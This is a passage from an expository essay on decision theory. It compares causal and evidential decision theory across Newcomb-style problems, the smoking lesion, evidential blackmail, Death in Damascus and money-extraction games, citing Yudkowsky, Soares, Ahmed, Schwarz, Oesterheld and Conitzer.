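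The causal theorist replies that a player's choice doesn't affect what the copy does. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Weirich discusses two players who know that they are psychological twins. One player's cooperation is good evidence that the other cooperates, but doesn't cause it, so each is better off defecting. He says that certainty changes nothing when a predictor is perfectly reliable, and the same reasoning applies to a perfect copy. On this view, if both copies cooperate, each gets 2 but would have got 3 by defecting.

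According to Carlsmith, that payoff of 3 was never available. But its impossibility can't be his whole argument, because in a deterministic world everything an agent doesn't do is impossible given the past and the laws of nature, and the agent still has to compare its options somehow. Wolfgang Schwarz describes the difficulty this creates for causal decision theory. It seems that if the agent had acted differently, no law would have been broken and the universe would not have begun differently. Under determinism, these two claims appear to conflict. J. Dimitri Gallow has argued that both can be true, but Schwarz isn't convinced.

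The twins' case is also odd because, although some programs cooperate in this game and others defect, no deterministic program, run correctly twice on the same inputs, cooperates in one room and defects in the other. To get the 3, we have to imagine that one machine departs from its program while the other follows it. A causal theorist will say that we should evaluate any act this way, since an intervention is just such a local departure.

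Sometimes one machine really can act differently from its copy. Suppose a programmer can alter one of the machines after the copying but before the game. Making it defect raises its payoff from 2 to 3 if the other machine is going to cooperate, and from 0 to 1 if the other is going to defect. Soares and Fallenstein agree that the programmer should make it defect, and that causal decision theory gets this right. If she is instead writing the program before the copying, she should make it cooperate, because both machines will run what she writes and they will get 2 each instead of 1. Causal decision theory gets this right as well, since what she writes causes both acts.

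The disagreement is about the machine that nobody alters. Causal theorists think defecting is the better choice for it simply because it chooses after the copying, when it can no longer affect the other machine. But the programmer's alteration succeeds in a different situation. She can't influence the other machine's act either, but that act doesn't follow hers, so she can produce a mismatch, which the unaltered machine can't do. Her success therefore doesn't show that defecting is better whenever the other's act can't be influenced, and a causal theorist needs another argument to extend the advice from her to the machine.

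The programmer loses her advantage if a copy of her is in an identical room beside the other machine. Suppose both machines will cooperate unless someone alters them. Each programmer reasons that she can't affect the other machine, so she makes her own defect. Each machine then gets 1 instead of the 2 it would have got if both programmers had left the programs alone. The programmers now face the prisoner's dilemma themselves, and so does a machine that can rewrite its own program after being copied.

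## A blackmail letter that evidential decision theory pays

Evidential decision theory does better than causal decision theory in Newcomb's problem and in the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, but it has its own weakness as a rule for a machine. It favours acts that are evidence of good outcomes, even when those acts do nothing to cause the outcomes.

### The smoking lesion

Brian Skyrms's smoking lesion problem, from 1980, is set in an imaginary world where a lesion (a gene, in some versions) makes people love smoking and usually gives them lung cancer. Smoking itself doesn't cause the cancer. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, 99% of people with the lesion and 1% of people without it get the cancer, which is always fatal. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. She can't observe whether she has the lesion.

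Suppose that 68% of smokers have the lesion, and 32% of non-smokers. A smoker's chance of avoiding cancer is then 0.3236 and a non-smoker's is 0.6764, which gives these evidential scores in dollars:

- smoking: 0.3236 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 324,600
- not smoking: 0.6764 × 1,000,000 = 676,400

On these figures, the evidential rule recommends not smoking. But not smoking wouldn't change whether she has the lesion. The causal rule uses the same probability of cancer for both acts, so it recommends smoking, which is worth $1,000 more.

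Lewis called the evidential approach "an irrational policy of managing the news". Gallow adds in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* that the evidential rule can recommend an act because it brings welcome news, even though another act would have left things better. If the rule does recommend that she not smoke, following it leaves her $1,000 worse off, because a policy of not smoking has no effect on who has the lesion.

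The problem looks much like Newcomb's. In both, something already settled determines whether the agent gets a million, and she decides whether to take a sure thousand. Gibbard and Harper concluded that a consistent person must either take both boxes and smoke, or take one box and abstain. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree, and their argument relies on *precommitment*, which means binding oneself in advance to an act that one would not choose when the time came. Before the predictor makes its forecast, a causal theorist would bind herself to taking one box, because that would make the box much more likely to be full. She would refuse to bind herself not to smoke, because that would cost her $1,000 without changing whether she has the lesion.

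### The tickle defence

Evidential theorists can reply that their rule, properly applied, lets her smoke. The philosopher Ellery Eells developed this reply, the tickle defence from the exam example, in the early 1980s. It starts from how a lesion could make people smoke, presumably by giving them a craving (the "tickle") that influences their choice.

Here is an invented population of a thousand people that produces the percentages above:

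| | Smokers | Smokers with the lesion | Non-smokers | Non-smokers with the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craving | 400 | 320 | 100 | 80 |
| No craving | 100 | 20 | 400 | 80 |
| Everyone | 500 | 340 | 500 | 160 |

In the bottom row, smoking is a sign of the lesion. But in the top row, 80% of both smokers and non-smokers have the lesion, and in the second row, 20% of both do. Smoking is correlated with the lesion in the whole population only because people with a craving are more likely both to have the lesion and to smoke.

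The agent knows whether she has a craving before she decides. If she has one, her probability of having the lesion rises to 0.8. Once she has taken the craving into account, neither smoking nor abstaining is further evidence about the lesion, so her chance of avoiding cancer is 0.206 either way. Smoking scores $207,000 and not smoking $206,000, so the evidential rule favors smoking, as the causal rule does.

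Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, describes the manoeuvre in statistical terms. The lesion is a *confounder*, a common cause that makes two things correlate although neither causes the other. An analyst removes the misleading correlation by holding the confounder fixed. The agent can't do this because she can't observe the lesion, but the craving lies on the path from the lesion to smoking, and holding the craving fixed works just as well.

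The defence works when the lesion affects her choice only through her beliefs and desires, and she knows these well enough. It fails if she is badly mistaken about what she wants, or if the lesion also affects how she reasons from her desires to a choice, because her conclusion would then be new evidence about the lesion.

The defence seems right for ordinary addictions, and even Yudkowsky and Soares, who reject the evidential rule, accept that it handles this problem. They call the smoking lesion "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it. If everyone in the agent's population followed the evidential rule and abstained, smoking wouldn't correlate with the lesion. To keep the correlation, we have to suppose that the people around her decide differently and that she doesn't know this.

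The defence can also cost an evidential theorist the million in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor bases the prediction only on the player's beliefs and desires, and she knows what they are, then her choice gives her no further evidence about the prediction, and she should take both boxes under the evidential rule. Eells accepted this conclusion. An evidential theorist who wants to take one box has to say that the predictor detects something the player doesn't know until she chooses.

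### The scandal and the letter

Soares and Fallenstein designed their Evidential Blackmail problem as a case where the tickle defence doesn't apply. A machine has grown rich by playing the stock market. It hears rumours about the chief executive of a company it has invested in, and assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would force him to resign. If there is a scandal, the machine will lose $150 million.

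An AI researcher with a reputation for honesty has the machine's source code and can predict its behaviour perfectly. She finds out whether there is a scandal. She also predicts whether the machine would pay her $100 million on receiving a certain letter. She sends the letter only if exactly one of these statements is true:

- there is a scandal
- the machine will pay

The letter explains the whole procedure, without revealing which statement is true, and asks for the money. There are four possibilities:

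| | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) |
|---|---|---|
| Machine would pay | Gets the letter, loses $100 million | Gets no letter, loses $150 million |
| Machine would refuse | Gets no letter, loses nothing | Gets the letter, loses $150 million |

Suppose the letter arrives. An evidential reasoner evaluates each act given that it has the letter. If it pays, there is no scandal, so it loses only the $100 million payment. If it refuses, there is a scandal, so it loses $150 million. The reasoner pays because paying is better news by $50 million.

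Now compare the two policies before the researcher has looked into anything. In millions of dollars:

- pay if the letter comes: 0.996 × (−100) + 0.004 × (−150) = −100.2
- refuse if the letter comes: 0.996 × 0 + 0.004 × (−150) = −0.6

Evidential decision theory loses this game by $99.6 million because it pays without preventing any scandals. Among a thousand such machines that pay, about 996 would get the letter and hand over the money, and the other four would suffer the scandal without warning. Among a thousand that refuse, four would also suffer the scandal, and the rest would never hear from the researcher.

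The tickle defence doesn't help here because nothing causes both the scandal and the payment, so there is no confounder to hold fixed. Before the letter comes, the probability of a scandal is 0.4% whether the machine is a payer or a refuser. The researcher creates the correlation by choosing when to write. A theatre school would create one in the same way if it admitted only applicants who can either sing or dance but not both. Singing and dancing may be unrelated among the applicants, but every student who can't sing can dance, even though giving up singing wouldn't teach anyone to dance.

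A machine that follows causal decision theory refuses to pay. In its causal graph, the scandal influences whether the researcher sends the letter, and the letter influences whether the machine pays, but paying does not influence whether there is a scandal. Let *p* be the probability the machine assigns to a scandal after receiving the letter. It expects to lose 150*p* million dollars if it refuses and 150*p* + 100 million dollars if it pays. Refusing is better for every *p*, and it is also the policy with the higher value.

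The causal rule correctly refuses to pay, but its reasoning is odd, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out. A causal reasoner that has refused believes that if it had paid, the letter would still have come, the scandal would still have happened, and it would be another $100 million poorer. In that imagined case, a perfect predictor has made a mistake. Functional decision theory, their own proposal, also refuses, but without imagining a mistaken predictor.

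### How good the predictor has to be

A perfect predictor matters more here than it did in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the researcher is right with probability *a*, about payers and refusers alike and whether or not there is a scandal, and that her letter now says that exactly one of "there is a scandal" and "I predict that you will pay" is true. For a machine that has the letter and refuses, the probability of a scandal is

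$$P(\text{scandal} \mid \text{letter, refuse}) = \frac{0.004\,a}{0.004\,a + 0.996\,(1-a)}$$

If the researcher's predictions are 99% accurate, someone who gets the letter and refuses to pay has only about a 0.28 probability of facing a real scandal. Scandals are so rare that the letter is more likely to be the result of a wrong prediction. Refusing then loses about $43 million in expectation and paying loses slightly over $100 million, so even evidential decision theory refuses. It pays only if the accuracy is above about 99.8%.

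The threshold is lower with different stakes. Yudkowsky and Soares retell the story as XOR Blackmail ("XOR" means exclusive *or*, which is true when exactly one of two statements is true). A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000, and the letter asks for $1,000. If the rumour also has a 0.4% chance of being true, she pays under the evidential rule once the predictor's accuracy is above about 53%.

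In *termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects to the name because people don't normally call this kind of letter blackmail. The predictor didn't bring the termites and doesn't threaten to do anything. He also describes how the predictor could make a living by finding property owners who follow the evidential rule, checking that they don't have termites, and writing to them. Someone known to refuse to pay could get the letter only if she did have termites, so for her it would be a free and valuable warning.

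### What an evidential theorist can say

Richard Jeffrey, a leading evidential theorist, proposed that an agent should make only a *ratifiable choice*, one that still looks best once the agent is confident of making it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that this doesn't help with the letter, because an evidential agent pays even if it knows it is going to pay. That is true if the agent still treats its acts as evidence, since refusing would still be evidence of a scandal. But if it compares the acts by their causal effects, refusing is the only ratifiable choice. A machine that is confident of paying should also be confident that there is no scandal, so it would do better to keep its $100 million. The proposal therefore saves the machine's money only by using the sort of causal comparison that the evidential rule was supposed to avoid.

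The machine would also be safe if it were certain that it wouldn't pay, because the evidential rule can't score an act with probability zero. Yudkowsky and Soares don't accept this defense. They cite the philosopher James Joyce's argument that a theory can't be called the correct account of rational choice if somebody else has to identify the best act first and convince the agent that it will choose it.

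Their Cosmic Ray problem shows how the agent's expectations can also cost it money. The agent can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will reverse its choice, in which case it will need a $1,000 check-up. An agent that is almost certain it will take $1 regards taking $100 as a sign that a ray has hit it, which would leave it $900 worse off. So it takes the $1, as it expected to.

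In *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), his book-length defence of the evidential rule, Arif Ahmed offers a more direct way to justify paying. He considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which the player can see into both boxes. Across all players, those who take one box still do better on average. Ahmed would nevertheless take both, because he can see which smaller group of players he belongs to. Among players who see a full box, those who take both boxes get $1,000 more than those who take one.

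The same reasoning applies to the letter. Among machines that have received it, payers lose $100 million and refusers lose $150 million, so an evidential theorist can say that payers do better in the group that matters. This reply is consistent, and it explains why paying can seem sensible once the letter has arrived. But the refusers received the letter only because they had a scandal, and the payers received it only because they didn't. Comparing them is like judging a medicine by comparing healthy people who take it with sick people who don't. An evidential reasoner who thought about the letter before it came would agree that refusing is the better policy, by the full $99.6 million.

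Lewis also charged that evidential decision theory "commends the ostrich as rational". Ahmed (2021), in *Evidential Decision Theory*, recommends thinking about what decisions reveal instead of what they cause, so he needs to answer this charge. According to Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, he would reserve the insult for a theory that recommends manipulating one's beliefs directly, for instance by taking a pill that makes everything seem fantastic. Evidential decision theory doesn't recommend the pill, as Isaacs and Levinstein agree. But this only settles how to use the word "ostrich", because the machine still pays $100 million and gets nothing for it.

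### Paying to dilute bad news

An evidential theorist might also dismiss the letter because it needs an exotic predictor. Isaacs and Levinstein therefore constructed a case without one. Kidnappers toss a fair coin in private. They will torture their prisoner, John, if it lands tails and let him go if it lands heads. Before they do either, he sits in a cell for two rounds, and a light flashes in each. The light is red with probability 0.9 if the coin landed tails, and green with probability 0.9 if it landed heads.

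Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to rig the device so that any later flash will also be red. The kidnappers erase his memory after each round, and he is certain that he always makes the same choice when he sees red. He is now looking at a red light and doesn't know which round it is.

If he doesn't pay, his probability of torture is 0.9. If he does pay, he must be someone who pays whenever he sees red, so this may be the second round and he may have rigged the light himself in the first. That makes the red light weaker evidence of tails. Isaacs and Levinstein adjusted the case so that the main theories of how to reason in such situations agree, and in that version his probability of torture if he pays is about 0.867. Under evidential decision theory, he should therefore pay, as long as he cares enough about avoiding torture relative to keeping a dollar.

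Payers get tortured exactly as often as non-payers, but they see more red lights, so each red light is weaker evidence of torture. The tickle defence doesn't help here because the evidence comes from the choice itself, not from a desire that John could notice beforehand. The case depends on memory loss, although Isaacs and Levinstein say that a pair of twins who are sure to choose alike would work instead. They concede that requiring choices to be ratifiable would probably change the verdict, but they distrust such requirements, partly because in some problems no act satisfies them.

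In the long run, followers of evidential decision theory also lose a series of bets devised by Frank Arntzenius. *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) describes a sequence of choices in which they predictably do worse than causal theorists.

### Leaving the computer alone

Vassend's own objection, published in the philosophy journal *Ergo*, involves no predictor and no peculiar correlation. Your computer works most of the time but occasionally freezes. There is no repair shop nearby and you know nothing about computers. You should leave it alone, and you can work this out from two claims without knowing any exact probabilities:

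1. Leaving it alone won't affect the probability that it works.
2. Tinkering with it will lower that probability.

Vassend argues that evidential decision theory can't accept both. To see why, suppose that the computer works with probability 0.95, that it works with probability 0.5 given that you tinker, and that you will tinker with probability *t*. Your overall probability that it works has to be the average of its probabilities given each act, weighted by how likely you are to do each. If leaving it alone makes no difference, as the first claim says, the probability given that act is also 0.95, and the average is

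$$0.5\,t + 0.95\,(1-t) = 0.95 - 0.45\,t$$

This is below 0.95 for any *t* above zero, which contradicts the figure we started with. Holding confounders fixed doesn't remove the contradiction, since there aren't any. Vassend says that the proof doesn't require agents to have probabilities for their own acts, only that their other probabilities be consistent with some such assignment. But *t* = 0 is one such assignment, and it produces no contradiction. The proof therefore also has to assume some chance of tinkering.

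The causal rule is consistent with both claims. Suppose a hidden component is equally likely to be in either of two settings, a second component matches it 95% of the time, and the computer works when they match. Leaving the computer alone changes nothing in the causal graph, so the probability that it works stays at 0.95. Forcing the second component into either setting cuts its connection to the first, so the probability drops to 0.5.

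An evidential theorist can reject the first claim and say that leaving the computer alone *raises* the probability that it works. If *t* is 0.1, for example, the overall probability is 0.905, and it rises to 0.95 when you learn that you won't tinker. This belief seems reasonable and leads to the right decision, so the evidential rule doesn't lose anything here.

Vassend answers that a theory should also get the reasons right. You expect the computer to work because it usually has, and going to see a film instead of repairing it shouldn't change that expectation. If an evidential theorist could adopt the 0.95 and the 0.5 from the causal picture as her conditional probabilities, she could also use the causal probability of cancer in the smoking lesion case, and she would never have needed the tickle defence.

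## Death in Damascus, and bets that causal decision theory loses

In Newcomb's problem a causal theorist doesn't need to know what the predictor probably did, because taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more either way. In other games, her best act by the causal rule depends on how likely each prediction is, and her estimate of that shifts as she makes up her mind.

### An appointment in one of two cities

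Gibbard and Harper took the best-known example from an old story that Somerset Maugham used in his play *Sheppey*. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then says "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man rides to Aleppo that night, and the next day Death knocks on his door there. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

In the philosophers' version, the man knows how Death works. Weeks ahead, Death writes a time and a city in an appointment book, based on highly reliable predictions. The man will die if and only if the book names the city he is in at that time. He knows that he has an appointment tomorrow, but not in which city.

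Let surviving be worth 10 and dying 0, and let *d* be his probability that the appointment is in Damascus. The causal rule gives these scores:

- riding to Aleppo: 10*d*
- staying in Damascus: 10(1 − *d*)

So he should ride if *d* is above 0.5. But *d* depends on what he expects himself to do. If Death's predictions are 99% accurate, then as soon as the man settles on one city, the other looks far better. When he is sure that he will ride, *d* is 0.01, so riding is worth 0.1 and staying 9.9. When he is sure that he will stay, riding is worth 9.9 and staying 0.1.

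Neither city is a ratifiable choice, to use Jeffrey's term. To test an act, suppose that the agent is certain to choose it, work out what she should then believe about the prediction, and use those beliefs to score all her acts by the causal rule. The act is ratifiable if no other act scores higher. Taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem passes, since a player who is certain to do so expects the closed box to be empty and still prefers $1,000 to nothing. Taking one box fails. (Some learning algorithms can settle only on ratifiable choices.)

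The evidential rule ranks the cities equally, because each scores 0.1. According to LessWrong's entry *Death in Damascus*, an evidential reasoner would go wherever his last day would be more comfortable. Causal decision theory doesn't lose this game either, since the man has only two policies and both are worth 0.1.

### The psychopath button

In *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (2007), Andy Egan described a case where the causal rule seems to give plainly bad advice. A woman has a button in front of her that would kill all psychopaths. She would like them all dead, unless she is one herself. She is highly confident that she isn't, and also that only a psychopath would press the button. Pressing it wouldn't turn her into one. Schwarz, in *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)*, gives the outcomes these utilities:

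| | She is a psychopath | She isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Presses | −90 | 10 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 |

If she is 95% confident that she isn't a psychopath, pressing scores 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−90) = 5. Doing nothing scores 0, so the causal rule seems to recommend pressing. Egan thinks this verdict is wrong, because pressing would give her excellent evidence that she was about to die.

No one has predicted her choice, and a policy of not pressing wouldn't make her any less likely to be a psychopath. So the objection is to the advice itself and doesn't depend on the policy having a lower value. Ahmed (2010), also a critic of causal decision theory, argues in *Smokers and psychos* that if Newcomb's problem doesn't already refute the theory, Egan's cases don't either.

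### Deliberating until the beliefs settle

Brian Skyrms, Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce developed a reply for the causal rule. The score of 5 for pressing depends on beliefs that the woman can't keep. Once she inclines towards pressing, she has evidence that she is a psychopath, and pressing looks worse. Under *deliberational* causal decision theory, she should therefore treat her own inclinations as evidence and recalculate until her beliefs about what she will do stop changing. She may end up undecided between acts that look equally good.

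If the man in Damascus thinks it 60% likely that he will ride to Aleppo, the probability that Death will be there is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or 0.598. Riding scores 4.02 and staying scores 5.98, so he leans back towards staying. His estimate is stable only at 50%, where each city scores 5.

For the button, let *x* be the woman's probability that she will press. Schwarz's figures treat pressing and being a psychopath as going together perfectly, so *x* is also her probability of being a psychopath. Pressing then scores

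$$10(1-x) - 90x = 10 - 100x$$

which equals the score for doing nothing when *x* is 0.1. She ends up 90% inclined to leave the button alone. The result is sensitive to that assumption. If 5% of the people who leave the button alone are psychopaths too, she settles at about a 5% chance of pressing. If more than 10% of them are, doing nothing becomes ratifiable and she can simply decide not to press.

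Schwarz also points out that it is hard for an agent to end up in the situation the original case describes. If pressing were rational and she knew that she was rational, she would expect to press, and then she couldn't be confident that she wasn't a psychopath.

The deliberational reply removes most of the embarrassment, but it leaves a one-in-ten chance of pressing, which may still be too high for anyone who thinks pressing is crazy. In *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Ahmed asks how the agent can be 90% confident that she won't press if she is indifferent between pressing and not pressing. It sounds as if something else is making the decision for her. Schwarz compares her to a donkey between two equally good stacks of hay, which could settle on one while remaining indifferent. But he accepts part of Ahmed's objection, since on his own model some process below the level of reasoning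 eventually picks the act, and the agent controls only the odds.

Ahmed's main argument against the reply uses a second button, B, which also kills all psychopaths. Pressing B costs a small fee but isn't evidence that the person pressing it is a psychopath. Everyone can agree that pressing B is better than doing nothing. Between B and the original button, A, a causal theorist must prefer A, since the psychopaths die either way and A is free. Ahmed argues that the theorist therefore has to admit that pressing A is better than doing nothing.

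Schwarz answers that the value of pressing A depends on the other options. When the choice is between A and B, a causal reasoner expects to press A and should conclude that she is probably a psychopath, so she expects about −90. When the alternative is to do nothing, she settles on a 10% probability that she is a psychopath, and pressing A is worth 0. Ahmed's chain of preferences would hold only if her beliefs about herself were the same in both situations. This seems right, but it means a causal theorist can't rank two acts without knowing the third.

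### A coin that Death can't predict

Being undecided can cost the man money. The LessWrong entry describes a bet that Yudkowsky raised in conversation with Joyce. As part of his choice between the cities, the man can buy a ticket for $1 that pays $11 if he survives. His deliberation has left him at 50% on each city, so he thinks he has an even chance of surviving wherever he goes. He therefore values the ticket at $5.50 and buys it. But if Death predicts his final destination with 99% accuracy, the ticket pays out only one time in a hundred, so it is worth 11 cents.

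In "Dicing with Death" (2014), Ahmed adds a merchant who, for a small fee, will toss a fair coin to decide which city the man goes to. Death can predict whether the man will accept, but not how the coin will land. Accepting therefore gives him an even chance of survival, whereas choosing a city himself means almost certain death.

The causal rule never recommends accepting. Lu's *On Dicing with Death* reproduces Ahmed's proof, which runs roughly as follows. The two cities score 10*d* and 10(1 − *d*), which add up to 10, so at least one scores 5 or more whatever the man believes. The coin scores 5 minus the fee, because it has an even chance of sending him away from Death wherever Death is. So at least one city always scores higher than the coin, by at least the fee.

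If the fee is worth 1, tossing the coin has a policy value of 4 and going to either city without tossing has a policy value of 0.1. A man who turns the merchant down to save the fee gives up 3.9 in policy value, and he would turn the coin down even if it cost almost nothing.

Schwarz replies, in a blog post also called *Dicing with death*, that the verdict depends on what else Death can predict. A causal reasoner who is exactly undecided needs something to break the tie, and to him the outcome will look random. Death might or might not be able to foresee it. With a fee of 1, the average payoffs that Schwarz works out are these:

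| What Death can predict | Undecided causal reasoner | Evidential reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the tie-break nor the coin | 5 | 4 |
| The coin only | 5 | 0 |
| The tie-break only | 0 | 4 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

(The figures treat Death's predictions as perfect where he can make them. In the first row the evidential reasoner pays for a coin he doesn't need. In the second he may as well pick a city, which Death foresees.)

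In Ahmed's case, the third row, Schwarz argues that the causal rule doesn't recommend staying undecided, because a man who knows that Death can predict the tie-break knows that indecision will kill him. Deciding on a city looks better, but any inclination towards one city makes the other look better still. If he is certain to toss the coin, going straight to Aleppo looks slightly better, since it offers the same chance without the fee. So no choice or state of indecision is stable.

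Schwarz calls this "a little awkward", but he thinks it has some appeal. Suppose the merchant's price is both of the man's arms. If the man is confident that he will pay, then Death's location doesn't depend on the coin, and he could have the same even chance of surviving without giving up his arms. Perhaps none of his options is rational, and people favour the coin only because they assume that one must be. Schwarz also considers a tie-breaking rule for such cases, which scores each state of mind using the beliefs the man would have in it. Under this rule, tossing the coin scores best. But if the man is certain of what he will do, these are the same scores that evidential decision theory would give, so this defence of causal decision theory relies on its rival's way of scoring options.

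Lu argues that the intuition in favour of the coin becomes doubtful once one tries to explain how Death could foresee everything about a man's choices but not the fall of a coin. If so, a causal theorist can accept the counterintuitive verdict. But such a predictor isn't very mysterious when the chooser is a machine. If a deterministic program were connected to a source of quantum noise, someone with a copy of the program could predict whether it would consult the noise, but not what the noise would be.

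### Two boxes at a dollar each

In the games so far, the causal reasoner either ends up with less than other players or is in a terrible position whatever he does. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) wanted a game where he gives someone money when he could have walked away. Newcomb's problem is not such a game, because the causal reasoner expects the closed box to be empty and would never pay more than $1,000 to play.

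Their game is called Adversarial Offer. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted his choice and put $3 in each box she predicted he *wouldn't* buy. Both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75. The buyer cares only about his average winnings, and he has no coin or other randomising device that she can't predict.

Whichever box he buys, it contains money only if the seller was wrong about him. On average he makes

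$$0.25 \times 3 - 1 = -0.25$$

so he loses 25 cents. The evidential rule gives each box this score and recommends buying neither.

A causal reasoner can't affect yesterday's prediction, so he uses his probability that a box has money in it *before* taking his own choice into account. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be his probabilities that the seller predicted he would buy the first box and the second box, and $p_0$ his probability that she predicted he would buy neither. The three add up to 1. The first box is full if she predicted the second box or neither, and similarly for the second, so

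$$P(\text{first full}) + P(\text{second full}) = (p_0 + p_2) + (p_0 + p_1) = 1 + p_0$$

The sum is at least 1, which means that at least one of the boxes has a probability of 0.5 or more of being full. Buying that box scores at least

$$0.5 \times 3 - 1 = +0.50$$

and the causal rule recommends buying it. The buyer expects to make at least 50 cents and the seller expects to make 25 cents from him. As soon as he has paid, he agrees with her. Having seen which box he chose, he thinks it is empty with probability 0.75 and wishes he had kept his dollar.

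He can't avoid the loss by looking for a ratifiable choice, because there isn't one. If he were certain to buy the first box, the second would be full with probability 0.75 or more and would look worth at least $1.25 after the price. If he were certain to buy nothing, at least one box would look even better. Deliberating until his beliefs settle leaves him undecided between the boxes, each of which looks worth 50 cents after the price. If the seller can foresee which one he ends up taking, he still loses 25 cents on average.

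The seller doesn't need to be very accurate. Suppose she is right with probability 0.5 + *ε* about a buyer who always buys one of the boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that she profits by filling a box with any amount between $2 and $2/(1 − 2*ε*). With 55% accuracy, she could put in $2.10. The causal reasoner expects to gain at least 5 cents but loses about 5.5 cents on average.

### Paying to be left alone

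A causal theorist might say that "on average" begs the question, since the two sides disagree about how to calculate averages. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore extended the game so that the buyer is certain to lose money. A scheme that guarantees a loss to someone who willingly accepts each step is called a Dutch book.

Their first idea was to let the buyer return his box for a small fee once he regretted buying it. That doesn't work, because a buyer who knows he will return the box may not buy it. Instead they added a step before the sale. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The buyer knows all the rules, and he can't bind himself on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday.

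The buyer could refuse on Monday, buy nothing on Tuesday and lose nothing. But if he follows the causal rule, he knows on Monday that he will buy a box on Tuesday, and he treats that purchase like any other event he expects. The box will probably be empty, and he will lose 25 cents on average. Paying 20 cents now is cheaper, so he pays. An evidential reasoner who knew he would be following the causal rule by Tuesday would also pay, so the loss comes from the rule he will use on Tuesday.

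Changing one's mind over time isn't always a fault. A causal theorist who would bind herself to taking one box in Newcomb's problem before the predictor examines her may still have a reason to take both afterwards, because she can no longer influence what goes into the box. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that nothing similar happens between Monday and Tuesday. The seller has already made her prediction when she offers to cancel, and the buyer learns nothing new overnight. He views the purchase differently on Tuesday only because it is now his present choice.

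### What a causal theorist can say

The simplest defence is that no one could set up these games, because perfectly rational buyers might be impossible to predict. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that people are fairly predictable even when being predictable hurts them. They cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that, by October 2020, had reportedly won 61% more often than it had lost in about 2.2 million rounds against humans. The defence looks hopeless for a deterministic computer program, because a seller with its source code can predict its choice by running it.

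But the method of prediction matters, as it did for the philosophy student on the game show. If the buyer knows that the seller expects left-handed people to buy the left-hand box, he can work out which box is empty and buy the other. Neal raises a related doubt about Newcomb insurance, another game with a sequence of decisions. He argues that no one could set up this game in practice without simulating the player's thoughts, and that reasonable ways of resolving any instability in the causal rule would then lead to a sensible decision.

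The buyer would make money on average by tossing a coin the seller can't predict, because she would be right only half the time. But the causal rule never strictly prefers tossing a coin to buying whichever box looks better. It allows a toss only when the boxes look equally good, and then it also allows him to take the first one in alphabetical order, which is easy to predict. The seller can also discourage him from using a coin by emptying both boxes if she sees him toss one. Tossing would then *cause* him to lose his dollar, so the causal rule forbids it.

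In defence of the causal rule, Weatherson argues more generally that for almost any two theories, each does better on average than the other in some case. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept something close to this, since a game that paid people for following a particular theory would leave everyone else worse off by comparison. They think Adversarial Offer is worse for a theory than such a game, because the buyer can leave without losing anything but chooses not to, and because his choice gives other people a reason to seek him out.

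Other causal theorists would change how the rule handles risk. Solomon's *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* does this for the Frustrater, a case by Spencer and Wells that closely resembles Adversarial Offer. A buyer who sees an even chance of gaining $2 or losing $1 may well be cautious enough to decline. He would need to be much more cautious with a better predictor, because a seller who is 99% accurate can put $90 in a box and still make 10 cents on average, while the causal reasoner sees an even chance of gaining $89 or losing $1. Caution doesn't help the man in Damascus, since one of the cities always looks at least as safe as the coin and costs less. Solomon concedes that risk aversion can't be the whole story and that pure instability remains an open problem for causal theorists.

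A more promising change is to stop assuming that the buyer has a single probability for each box. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that he could use several sets of probabilities, including one where the first box is probably empty and one where the second is, and judge each act by the set that gives it the lowest expected payoff. Both boxes then look like bad purchases, so he keeps his dollar. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that is $1,000 better under every set. Someone using the same rule in Damascus would buy the coin, because it scores 4 whatever the probabilities are, while each city has a set under which going there means almost certain death. The drawback is that someone using this rule also turns down many good bets whenever he is unsure of the odds.

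The buyer could also use the causal rule to choose a whole policy at the first decision and then stick to it. On Monday, "refuse to pay and buy nothing" is clearly better than "pay 20 cents", so he avoids the certain loss. But the original offer involves only one decision, so he still buys a box there and loses money on average.

It is also unclear from what point in time such a buyer should judge his policy. Suppose someone decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans her brain on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. On Thursday, the best policy is to take one box, because her policy can still affect the scan. If no one had offered her the peppermint, her first decision would have come on Saturday, and she would have taken both boxes. A similar difficulty arises if Monday's offer goes to the buyer's wife, who shares his beliefs, decision theory and bank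 account. She pays the 20 cents if she follows the ordinary causal rule, but Oesterheld and Conitzer can't say what she should do under the revised rule, since Tuesday's choice isn't hers.

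## Parfit's hitchhiker and predicted blackmail, which both theories lose

Causal decision theory loses Newcomb's problem, and evidential decision theory loses the game with the letter about the scandal, because it recommends paying. An agent could do well in both by switching theories at the right moments. Switching doesn't help in the next three games, where the player learns the predictor's move before she acts. An evidential player takes one box in Newcomb's problem because her choice is evidence about what the closed box contains. If she has already looked inside, her choice is no longer evidence about the contents, so both theories recommend the same losing choice.

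### The driver in the desert

The philosopher Derek Parfit devised the best-known example. An agent is dying in the desert when a driver stops and offers her a lift to the city in exchange for $1,000, which she would withdraw when they arrive. The driver can't make her pay once they are there, but can tell with 99% accuracy whether she is lying. Yudkowsky and Soares treat being left behind as equivalent to losing $1,000,000.

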